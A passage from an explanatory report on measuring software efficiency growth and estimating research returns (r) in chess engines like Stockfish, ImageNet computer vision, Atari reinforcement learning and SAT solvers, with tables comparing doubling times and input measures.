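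The maximum likelihood fit handles this jump better because it allows for jumps. But the data contain only one jump like this, so it is hard to estimate how often they occur. Such jumps were uncommon even in simulations of the fitted model. When Erdil and colleagues left the jump out of the first part of the data, the fitted distribution of random changes was almost a bell curve, and the prediction test mostly showed which model happened to allow slightly larger jumps. They therefore chose the 80% split to include the jump in the first part.

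Progress after the jump is harder to reconcile with the Jones law. If β is 0.476, a 3.4-fold rise in efficiency should slow further progress by 44% unless the number of tests rises. Instead, ratings in the same tournament rose faster, by about 137 points a year between versions 12 and 15, compared with about 42 between versions 8 and 11. With the estimated exponents, this acceleration would have required nearly 90 times as many tests, but at 23% a year, the number of tests grows only about tenfold in ten years.

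Luck may explain some of the acceleration, but NNUE probably also made new kinds of improvement possible, such as better network designs and training data. The Jones law has no term for new sources of improvement. The acceleration is less clear on an independent list, the Computer Chess Index (2026), where the yearly gain roughly doubled in two of the three rating columns and hardly changed in the third.

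### What test counts leave out

The number of tests depends on donated computers as well as on ideas. If Fishtest has spare capacity, the number of tests follows the supply of ideas more closely. If developers have more ideas than Fishtest can handle, the number rises whenever volunteers lend more machines. The developers may use the extra capacity for less promising ideas, so twice as many tests need not mean twice as many good ideas. This could be one reason λ is as low as 0.392.

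Tests also differ greatly in size, and one idea may need several. In December 2025, a developer let Stockfish's parallel searches share the corrections they make to their evaluations. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) includes the developer's comment that this took "quite a few tests", one of which ran to 83,200 games. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest FAQ*, a single processor core plays four short games in about two minutes, so this test would have taken one core about 29 days. In a count of tests, it has the same weight as a test that quickly rejects a bad idea.

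As improvements get smaller, each test needs more games to detect them. Halving the size of a gain roughly quadruples the number of games needed. The number of games has therefore probably grown faster than the number of tests, so counting games instead would lower the growth ratio. For example, if the average number of games per test had grown by 10% a year, the ratio would fall from 2.4 to 1.7.

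Fishtest can test a finished neural network, but its count does not include the work of training one. For version 14, the Stockfish team introduced a trainer that runs on graphics processors and produces a good network in a couple of hours. Some of the research was therefore left out of the measured input from about the time progress sped up.

Other projects contributed too. NNUE was first used in engines for shogi, or Japanese chess. Much of Stockfish's later training data came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses larger neural networks and normally runs on graphics processors. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela's developers supplied billions of positions for version 14 in 2021. For version 18, released in January 2026, the Stockfish team could train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, released in September 2026, the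 team used a Leela network to re-evaluate hundreds of billions of training positions.

Fishtest's count excludes research on Leela and the computing that produced these evaluations. If this outside effort grew faster than the number of tests, the estimate of r is too high. The efficiency measure also excludes computing done before a game begins. If a larger training run lets Stockfish play equally well in half the time, its measured efficiency doubles, no matter how much computing the training used.

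### How much Elo a faster computer is worth

The conversion formula assumes that doubling an engine's speed always adds 99 Elo, but the gain varies with the length of the game and the size of the speedup. In short games, small speedups added the equivalent of 146 points per doubling. In long games, a copy of Stockfish with eight times as much time as its opponent gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling.

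The effect of a wrong constant on r is easy to calculate. Suppose that true efficiency is A^k instead of A. The Jones law still holds, with the same λ but with β/k in place of β, so r is multiplied by k. The evidence that testing matters stays the same, but the size of r depends directly on the constant:

| Basis for the conversion | Elo per doubling of speed | r |
|---|---|---|
| Speedups of up to 16%, short games | 146 | 0.56 |
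| Speedups of up to 16%, long games (used in the study) | 99 | 0.83 |
| Eight times as long to think, long games | 73 | 1.13 |

If the conversion rate falls as engines improve, so that each doubling is worth fewer points, the formula understates recent progress and exaggerates the slowdown, which biases β upwards and r downwards. In the tournament between Stockfish versions, 20% more time was worth 38 points to version 7 but only 25 to version 15. However, later matches reported in Stockfish's *Useful data* gave values between 28 and 39 points for every release from version 5 to 17.1, with no strong trend.

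Draws may cause part of any decline. The Stockfish documentation gives an example match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. This convincing victory amounts to a lead of only about 60 Elo, but the lead would be about 390 without the draws. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the engine tester Adam Hair reports that the value of a doubling falls much less with strength if draws are left out.

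To reduce the number of draws, the Stockfish project often starts games from positions that clearly favour one side. The choice of positions can greatly affect the measured lead of one version over another. In long games, version 17 finished 164 points ahead of version 14 with one set of starting positions and 72 points ahead with another. The formula converts these leads into efficiency gains of 3.1 and 1.6 times.

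One can avoid Elo by giving the older engine more time until it plays evenly with the newer one. Version 14 needed about 6 times as long as version 17 in short games and about 16 times as long in long games. The figure of 16 is presumably an extrapolation, because the published results stop at 8 times as long, when version 14 was still losing. Over the 38 months between the two releases, these factors imply efficiency growth of 56% and 87% a year, compared with 36% from the Elo formula. If the formula understated growth by as much throughout the series, r would be between about 1.3 and 2.

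### Old engines on new computers

Version 17's advantage was greater in long games, which suggests that newer versions make better use of extra computation. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed an experiment to measure this effect and separate general improvements in software from those that depend on bigger computers.

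The experiment consists of two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer from its own time, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's computing power until the two are equally strong. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter increases the old engine's computing power until the two are equally strong. Suppose the new engine needs 1% of the old computer's power in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power in the second. The software has become 100 times as efficient at the old engine's original task, and the remaining factor of 100 in the second match comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

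The distinction matters for r because gains from adaptation depend on hardware as well as research. If computers stopped improving, researchers would eventually run out of these gains, even if they kept finding general improvements at the same rate.

Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result and suggested using Fritz, the engine that won the 1995 world computer championship, as the old engine. On the old computer, the new engine could use no more memory than Fritz had. Christiano also preferred to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if large computers had produced them, because including them could make human research look more productive than it was.

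Hippke had already tried something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern version of Stockfish would play as well on a 1994 home computer as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hippke put the gain from better algorithms at about a hundredfold, or ten years of hardware progress. However, the modern engine used a gigabyte of memory, which almost no home computer had in 1994. Hippke also found that engines based on neural networks lose more strength on slow computers than traditional engines do, so some of the gain from NNUE may depend on modern hardware.

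Hippke (2021) reports the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, a version of an engine that had won a world championship in 1992, ran on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. This result shows that the gap is very large but not how large, because any sufficiently stronger opponent would also have won every game.

Hippke then compared two more closely matched engines, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, in games of 30 seconds or less. Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match version 13. Over the same eight years, affordable processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Software efficiency therefore doubled about five times, and hardware speed about three times.

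### Ratings from self-play

Hippke's experiment also provides a check on Stockfish's own ratings, which come from games between its versions. In these games, version 13 was 631 points stronger than version 3. On the CCRL list, which rates many different engines, the gap was only 379 points. One possible reason for the difference is that a small improvement is especially effective against an opponent that otherwise plays the same way.

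The efficiency measure is less distorted than the ratings, because the matches behind the conversion constant were also self-play and probably exaggerated the value of extra speed, so the two errors partly cancel. The formula turns 631 points into an 82-fold gain and 379 points into a 14-fold gain, while the direct comparison gave 32-fold. A 32-fold gain means that efficiency grew by about 43% a year, rather than the 55% implied by the self-play ratings. If the same correction applied to the whole series, r would fall from 0.83 to 0.65.

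Comparing versions 14 and 17 directly had the opposite effect, raising r above 1. The statistical standard error of 0.15 excludes this uncertainty about how to measure efficiency, which may be several times larger.

Tests against other engines can make recent progress look even smaller. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) placed Stockfish 15 17 points above version 14 and level with version 13. In the project's own tournaments, version 15 was 109 to 151 points stronger than version 13. But the SSDF rating is poor evidence that Stockfish had stopped improving, because it was based on only 480 games and strong engines draw most of their games against each other.

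### Progress since the study

The Stockfish team has continued to publish the largest gain it measures for each major release. The last column of the table converts these gains into annual efficiency growth using the study's formula.

| Version | Release date | Elo gain over the previous major version | Annual growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | 29% |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | 27% |
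| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 23% |
| 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | 52% |

From version 15 to version 19, efficiency grew by at most 30% a year on average, well below the study's 55%. This is roughly what the estimated exponents predict. If the number of tests had kept growing by 23% a year, efficiency growth would have slowed from about 31% to 26% a year over this period. Version 19 gained almost as much in seven months as earlier releases did in 14 to 17 months, but one release is not enough to establish a new trend.

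Independent tests also found modest gains. In September 2025, Next Chess Move found that a development version led what was apparently Stockfish 15 by 106 points over 20,000 games. That amounts to efficiency growth of about 22% a year. The Computer Chess Index rates version 18 between 10 and 31 points above version 17, while the developers reported a gain of up to 46.

The slowdown may still be partly an effect of the Elo scale. Between versions 14 and 17, the time-based comparison gave efficiency growth of at least 56% a year, as fast as in the original study. If that measure is more accurate, this growth has not slowed in the way the fitted law predicts, and β is lower than 0.476.

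## Computer vision

Computer vision has no equivalent of the public record that Stockfish's developers keep of nearly every idea they test, because thousands of separate groups work in the field. The estimate of r for computer vision is therefore based on one average rate of progress and a count of authors.

Researchers usually measure progress on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) reports that it has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, and that its yearly contest began in 2010. The standard test uses about 1,000 of the categories and 1.28 million training images. A program has to label images it did not see in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which its first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five guesses.

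In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Some of that improvement came from bigger computers. To isolate software efficiency, researchers hold accuracy fixed and ask how much compute a network needs in training to reach it. They count compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

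training compute = operations per image × images in the training set × passes through the set

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared how much compute AlexNet and 15 later networks used to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. For most of the networks, they trained public versions with standard settings.

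AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training set, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes, at 0.39 billion operations per image. With about 22 times fewer passes and half the work per image, it needed 44 times less computation overall. The table shows the networks that set new records between the two.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per image | Total gain over AlexNet |
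|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 times | 0.38 times (an increase) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

Hernandez and Brown conclude that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew by 0.52 a year in natural log terms. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Some later networks were less efficient than AlexNet by this measure. VGG-11, for example, needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, though it was much more accurate by the end of its training.

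The result depends on some small decisions. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, which often raised its measured efficiency two- to fourfold with little effect on its final accuracy. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, and the annual growth rate about a tenth lower.

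The figures cover only the final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from automated search, and the 44-fold gain does not account for the compute used in that search. It also excludes AlexNet's advance over earlier programs, because the measurement starts with AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think the second omission could make their figure a large underestimate.

Savings in operations also differ from savings in time or money. Entrants in a contest called DawnBench cut the cost of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The operations needed for that accuracy fell only about tenfold in four years. The rest of the saving came from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware. Cutting operations may not save any time. *Calibrate to the Clock, Not to FLOPs* (2026) tested 66 ways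 of reducing the work that a trained vision network does per image. When the network processed 32 images at a time, 54 of them made it slower, although they cut operations by a factor of up to 2.7.

### Separating algorithms from compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model instead of a fixed target. They collected the published top-1 accuracy of 124 vision systems, along with each system's year, training compute and number of training images. They left out later re-implementations and systems designed by automated search. In slightly simplified notation, their model is

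P = σ(X) × σ(Y)

X = a₀ + a₁ (year − 2012) + a₂ log(compute)

Y = b₀ + b₁ (year − 2012) + b₂ log(images)

P is accuracy, X is effective compute, Y is effective data, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the model multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either one limits accuracy.

Comparing systems from the same year that used different amounts of compute shows how much compute matters, which determines a₂. Comparing systems from different years with similar compute and data shows how much the methods improved, which determines a₁ and b₁. One year of progress has the same effect on X as multiplying compute by e^(a₁/a₂), so a₁/a₂ is the annual growth rate of software efficiency.

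The estimates are 0.159 for a₁ and 0.154 for a₂. A year of better algorithms therefore had the same effect as almost tripling compute, or doubling it about every eight months. Averaging over bootstrap samples, Erdil and Besiroglu get a doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. They find no statistically significant improvement in the use of data.

To divide the credit for an advance, they change the year, compute and data one at a time and record how much the predicted accuracy rises at each step. These increases depend on the order of the changes, so they average over all six orders, which gives the Shapley values. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and later network, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data.

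This separation is uncertain, partly because most of the 124 systems are from the later years. In 2% to 5% of bootstrap samples, a very different set of parameters fits best. The model also assumes a constant rate of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they cannot tell from their data whether the rate was constant. Some of the gains may depend on scale. They cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a small vision transformer (a newer type of network) only as much compute as a 1989 network had used, and it performed poorly.

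### Why the two rates differ

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so new methods save less. For a very hard target, the old methods might need an almost unlimited amount. Their own model shows the effect:

| Top-1 accuracy required | Time for the compute needed to halve |
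|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The effect is very large at the top of the range but small elsewhere. At AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, the model predicts a halving time of under eight months, whereas Hernandez and Brown found 16. They found almost the same halving time, 17 months, for the harder ResNet-50 target, so the choice of target explains little of the gap.

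The other suggested reason is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software libraries, which may have hidden some progress. But they counted operations, and a faster library shortens a training run without changing the number of operations. Library speed matters more for systems whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time and hardware, because they often assumed the same 30% use of the chips' capacity. Modern code can still help an old network in other ways. Hernandez and Brown believe their version of AlexNet started from better initial values than the original, which would make later gains look smaller.

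Chance could also explain the difference, since 16 months is well inside the interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. The faster estimate is based on many more systems, but the slower one needs fewer assumptions.

### The estimate of r

In their survey of estimation methods, Erdil and colleagues used the faster rate, which is 0.92 a year in log terms. With the number of authors growing by about 0.64 a year, their growth-ratio estimate is

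r = 0.92 / 0.64 ≈ 1.45

From 2012 to 2022, these rates compound to a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency and an almost 600-fold rise in the number of authors.

Their Bayesian estimate of r, updated on this single observation, has a median of 1.44 and a 90% credible interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The lower quartile is 1.24, so under the model the probability that r exceeds 1 is between 75% and 95%. The separate exponents are much less certain, with intervals from 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.1 for β.

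The growth ratio is less likely to be misleading for computer vision than for chess, because research effort grew so fast. With λ = 1, the growing term in A^β doubles every 13 months, and even with the chess value of λ = 0.39, it doubles in under three years. Early imbalances should therefore have faded well within the decade.

The credible interval is too narrow, however, because Erdil and colleagues treated the nine-month doubling time as exact. Its 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Dividing the corresponding rates of progress by the same author growth gives an r of 3.7 for the shortest doubling time and 0.51 for the longest. Measurement error in the output alone therefore produces a wider range than the published interval for r.

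### Who counts as a vision researcher?

Hardly anyone in vision used deep learning in 2012, so the count of authors with both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels started from almost nothing. Its growth rate is the sum of two others:

growth of labelled authors = growth of all vision authors + growth of the labelled share

Suppose, using invented percentages, that the share of vision authors with the deep-learning label rose from 2% to 80% in ten years. This 40-fold rise is equivalent to growth of 0.37 a year. The whole field would then have grown by only 0.27 a year, and r would be 3.4.

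Hernandez and Brown's investment figures give another broad measure of inputs. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. Their total grew by 0.28 a year. Much of this money bought companies or paid for sales staff, so it is a poor measure of vision research, but it shows how much the choice of input measure matters. The table gives the growth-ratio estimate of r for several inputs and both rates of progress.

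| Research input | Annual growth of input | r, doubling every 16 months | r, doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with both labels | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.45 |
| Hypothetical wider field | 0.40 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| AI investment, 2012–2018 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Hypothetical slow-growing field | 0.15 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

With the narrow count, r is above 1 using one study's estimate of progress and below 1 using the other's, but with any of the broader inputs it is above 1 using either estimate.

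A broader count is not always better. In 2012 most vision researchers were designing image features by hand, and their work did little to reduce the compute needed to train neural networks. Their later switch to deep learning was a real increase in the effort going into neural networks. But vision researchers borrowed the transformer from people working on translation, which is a good reason to count everyone who works on deep learning. That group also grew from a small base, so counting it might leave r close to 1.45. The broad counts that raise r most include people who had little to do with the measured progress.

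Adding compute for experiments to the input would instead lower the estimate of r. If experimental compute grew by 1.0 a year and mattered as much as the number of authors, the combined input grew by 0.82 a year and r falls to 1.13.

### Has the pace continued?

Apparently nobody has re-estimated the rate for image classification since 2022. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still gives the 44-fold gain and the 16-month doubling time. In October 2026, Tadepalli used the 2022 rate as one of four inputs to his estimate of AI efficiency. He also listed two 2025 estimates of r for vision, 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden and 1.26 from Ho and Whitfill, who counted papers instead of authors. Ho and Whitfill took their rate of progress from earlier work, so their lower r is not evidence that progress slowed.

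At the 2022 rate, the compute needed for a given accuracy would have fallen a further 40-fold by the end of 2026. Gains of that size seem physically possible. A rough calculation in *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, suggests that an ideal method could train a network to 89% accuracy on ImageNet with about ten billion times less compute than one leading network used. A reduction that large would take 25 years at the 2022 rate.

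Recent results on related problems are mixed. *Mirai* (2026) describes a training method for image-generating networks that reaches the same quality as the original method with 9.4 times less compute. It needs 40 passes through the data instead of 400, with 6.6% more operations per image. This is one comparison with one baseline, on a different task.

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, compared 13 contest entries by how quickly they trained networks to set targets, with the networks and hardware held fixed. Two of the nine tasks used ImageNet, with targets of about 77% accuracy. An updated version of the previous winner came first, and what was in effect a well-tuned version of AdamW, a standard older method, came second. This suggests that training rules alone have not improved dramatically, although the ranking pools all nine tasks and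 the contest excludes gains from better network designs.

A new measurement would also help test the estimate of r. The number of authors cannot keep growing by 0.64 a year for long. If its growth has fallen to 0.20 a year, an r of 1.44 implies that efficiency growth is slowing towards 0.29 a year, or a doubling every 29 months.

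## Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, observes the result, receives a reward such as points in a game, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Vision researchers measure software efficiency by the compute a network needs, but in reinforcement learning the scarce resource is often experience. For example, a robot arm is too slow, expensive and easy to break to practise a task ten million times.

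Sample efficiency measures how little experience a program needs to reach a given score:

sample efficiency = 1 / (samples needed to reach the score)

A sample is one step of interaction with the environment. A program that reaches a given score after 5 million samples is twice as efficient as one that needs 10 million.

### Doubling times from 2015 to 2020

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) uses training curves from published papers to measure how much experience each program needed to reach fixed scores. The main test was a set of 57 Atari video games, which the programs played from the screen image alone. On the usual scale, random play scores 0% and a professional tester with about two hours of practice scores 100%. Dorner used the median score across the 57 games.

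The baseline was DQN, a neural network from 2015 that learns to predict the future reward of each possible action. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. For each later program, Dorner recorded how many frames it needed to match DQN, then fitted an exponential curve to the best result so far at each publication date. A paper that failed to beat the record still added a data point at the existing record, so periods without a new record lowered the estimated rate of progress.

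Dorner also tried using only the papers that set records, and treating the record as a continuous series up to August 2020. The table gives the doubling times, in months, for the scores of DQN and three of its successors.

| Score to match | Best result at each paper's date | Record-setting papers only | Continuous series to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
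| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14 | 17 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |

The choice of method modestly affects the estimated doubling time for the first three scores. For C51, the strongest of the four, the record changed only once in three years, so the data hardly constrain the estimate.

The other tests were continuous-control tasks, in which a program moves the joints of a simulated robot to make it walk, run or spin an object. When programs received the robot's exact position and speed, doubling times ranged from 5 to 24 months and averaged 11. When programs worked from images, doubling times ranged from 4 to 9 months and averaged 5. Dorner considers the image results less reliable because they cover a shorter period. If the trend for one walking task continued, a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

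### The estimate of r

Erdil and colleagues needed only one average growth rate for their Bayesian method, so they reduced these results to a doubling time of 11 months for 2015 to 2019. This is both Dorner's estimate for matching DQN and the average for control tasks with exact positions. It equals log growth of 0.76 a year, or a 20-fold gain over four years. The number of reinforcement-learning authors had log growth of 0.46 a year, or about a sixfold increase over the same four years, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.66.

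Erdil and colleagues update on this single observation and get a median r of 1.58, with a 90% credible interval from 0.46 to 3.67. The lower quartile is 1.10, so under their model the probability that r exceeds 1 is between 75% and 95%. Ho and Whitfill's 2025 re-estimate, which counts papers instead of authors, also has a central value above 1.

The upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end, compared with three times for computer vision. This is mainly because the data cover four years instead of ten. Over a short period, r depends heavily on how fast the field was progressing at the start, which nobody measured. The table shows the values of r that the exact solution of the Jones law gives for different starting rates of progress, assuming that λ = 1, the number of authors grew steadily and luck had no effect.

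| Growth rate of efficiency at the start | r, reinforcement learning | r, computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average for the period | 4.5 | 1.67 |
| Equal to the average | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| Twice the average | 1.06 | 1.29 |

The number of vision authors rose almost 600-fold, so nearly all the effort came late in the decade and the starting rate had little influence on the total gain. The starting rate matters much more in reinforcement learning, where the number of authors rose only sixfold. Luck also matters more, because it has four years to average out rather than ten. If yearly luck varies equally in both fields, its effect on the average growth rate is about 1.6 times as large in reinforcement learning.

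As with computer vision, the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the doubling time. With the same growth in authors, a doubling time of 10 months gives a growth ratio of 1.8, and one of 18 months gives 1.0. Both doubling times come from the same Atari games, with different target scores. The average doubling times for the two kinds of control task give ratios of 1.7 and 3.7.

The author count is also a poor match for this output, because many researchers were not trying to save experience. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious Atari projects went from using 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. Dorner found that the best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers used as many frames as they liked, but every 23 months when they kept to 200 million. Roughly half the progress in scores therefore came from using more experience. The true r is higher than the estimate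 if effort on saving experience grew more slowly than the field as a whole, and lower if it grew faster.

### Trading compute for experience

A more basic weakness is that a program can save experience by using more compute. Its training cost is roughly

training compute = samples × updates per sample × compute per update

An update is one adjustment of the neural network. Most of these programs store their past experience and can learn from the same sample many times. If a new method halves the number of samples but makes three times as many updates per sample, sample efficiency doubles while training compute rises by 50%.

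Another way to make this trade is to learn a world model, a simulation of the environment. As *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains, the program then needs real experience only to build the simulation, and does its trial and error inside it. This simulated practice still uses compute.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, introduced BBF, a program that heavily reuses its experience. They tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows a program 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. BBF roughly matched DQN's performance with 500 times less experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks a larger network and more updates per sample as BBF's two most important techniques, and both need extra compute.

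The gain is much less than 500-fold when measured by the total number of updates. DQN made one update for every four actions, while BBF made eight for every action. Over a full training run, DQN therefore made 12.5 million updates and BBF made 800,000, a factor of 16 fewer. Each BBF update also takes more compute because the network is larger, so total compute fell by a factor of less than 16. Compute efficiency would then have doubled no more than once every 25 months from February 2015 to May 2023. With the number of authors growing at a rate of 0.46 a year throughout, the growth ratio would be at most 0.73.

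*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) extended BBF by training five copies of it together and averaging their predictions. Without using any more experience, this raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all scores, with human performance set to 1) from 0.84 to 0.96, while compute rose 8.1-fold. Enlarging BBF's single network to about the same total size as the five copies instead lowered the score to 0.72, even though it used 14 times as much compute as the original.

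To save compute, Feigenbaum and colleagues ran every program with two updates per action instead of BBF's usual eight. With eight, BBF scores 1.045, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Making four times as many updates may therefore raise the score with less compute than training five copies, although these results come from separate experiments.

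Some methods save both experience and compute. BBF performed about as well as EfficientZero, a 2021 program that plans with a world model, but needed only half a graphics processor for 10 hours. EfficientZero needed four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores for 8.5 hours. The trade-off between experience and compute may also have mattered less in the years used to estimate r. Dorner notes that network size stayed constant across the versions of DQN that make up most of the Atari comparison, and that most of the improvements needed only moderately more compute.

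Whether using more compute to save experience counts as progress depends on the application. For a robot that learns in a real factory, an hour of practice may cost far more than an hour of computing, so sample efficiency is a sensible output measure. Experience in a video game costs little. By 2019, a program called MuZero, running on tens of specialised chips, could process Atari frames 1,900 times as fast as DQN had. For software that learns in simulation, an r based on sample efficiency can greatly overstate how quickly research lowers the total cost.

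### Has progress continued since 2019?

Up to 2023, sample efficiency on Atari kept improving at a similar pace. BBF's 500-fold gain over DQN is about nine doublings in 99 months, or one every 11 months. Schwarzer and colleagues also report that BBF reached in two hours of play the level DQN reached in 256, which is a 128-fold gain, or a doubling every 14 months. Both comparisons can be correct if DQN improved little after its first 256 hours. The smaller gain is then the better measure, because sample efficiency depends on when a program first reaches a score.

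The gain does not seem to come from tuning BBF to the benchmark, since BBF also matched DQN with 500 times less experience on 29 games outside the 26 in Atari 100k. But part of the progress since 2019 reflects a change in priorities. Dorner reports that researchers made Rainbow, a program from 2017, more than ten times as sample-efficient at low levels of experience only by changing its settings, mainly to make more updates per sample. Earlier researchers could have done the same if saving experience had been their goal.

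Progress on Atari 100k appears to have stalled since 2024. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported an average score of 2.43 times the human level, compared with 2.25 for BBF and 1.95 for the original EfficientZero. Its median score, which a few very high scores cannot inflate, was 1.29, compared with 0.92 for BBF and 1.09 for the original EfficientZero. More than a year later, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder, and its own method averaged 1.34.

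The results from 2026 are no better. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 1.10. The method in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 17 points at the game Breakout and 1,320 at Asterix, while EfficientZero V2 had scored 400 and 61,810. Both newer methods used 100,000 actions and scored lower than EfficientZero V2. If sample efficiency had kept doubling every 11 months after March 2024, a program in November 2026 would have matched EfficientZero V2 with about 13,000 actions, or 15 minutes of play.

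This may partly reflect a shift in researchers' goals. For example, *Mixture-of-World Models* describes a single model that plays all 26 games, which is harder than training a separate program for each. Progress has also paused and recovered before. On the full set of 57 Atari games, Dorner found almost no progress in 2016, followed by rapid gains in 2017 after researchers began to predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average.

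If sample efficiency has not improved since BBF, the 128-fold gain implies an average doubling time of about 20 months from February 2015 to November 2026. If the number of authors also kept growing at the earlier rate, the growth ratio for the whole period would be about 0.9 instead of 1.66.

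## SAT solvers

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Suppose a user wants to install at least one of two programs, a and b. Program a needs a library, c, and program b crashes when c is present. As a formula, this is

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must contain at least one true item. This formula is satisfiable, because the user can install a and c without b, or b alone. Adding the clauses (not a or b) and (a or c) makes it unsatisfiable, because b and c must then both be true whether a is true or false, which breaks the third clause.

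A SAT solver is a program that finds a combination of true or false values that satisfies a logical formula, or proves that none exists. Three variables have eight combinations, but a hundred have about 10³⁰. Engineers use solvers to check software and circuit designs and to work out which software packages can run together. Mathematicians use them on combinatorial problems (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*). Nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. Because SAT is NP-complete, such a method would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But formulas from real applications are usually much easier than random ones, and solvers can handle some with millions of variables.

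### Learning from conflicts

In the early 1990s, the leading solvers used a method called DPLL. They guessed a value for one variable, worked out the consequences, and went back to try the other value if they reached a contradiction. In the five-clause example, guessing that a is true leads to a contradiction, so the solver goes back and tries false.

In the late 1990s, researchers developed conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a new clause that rules them out, in this case (not a). In a formula with thousands of other variables, the new clause can stop the solver from reaching the same contradiction again for each combination of their values. CDCL solvers also use better rules for choosing guesses, and data structures that let them ignore most clauses at each step. Later solvers simplify the formula before and during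 the search, delete learned clauses that seem unhelpful, and restart often.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested several solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style without special hardware tricks. On a modern computer, his DPLL solver solved 4 of 200 formulas and his CDCL solver solved 98. Simplifying the formulas beforehand raised these numbers to 45 and 104.

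### Old solvers on new computers

In their main experiment, Fichte and colleagues compared progress in software with progress in hardware. One team was three old solvers on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon processor, and the other was three new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per formula. The researchers also ran each team's solvers on the other computer.

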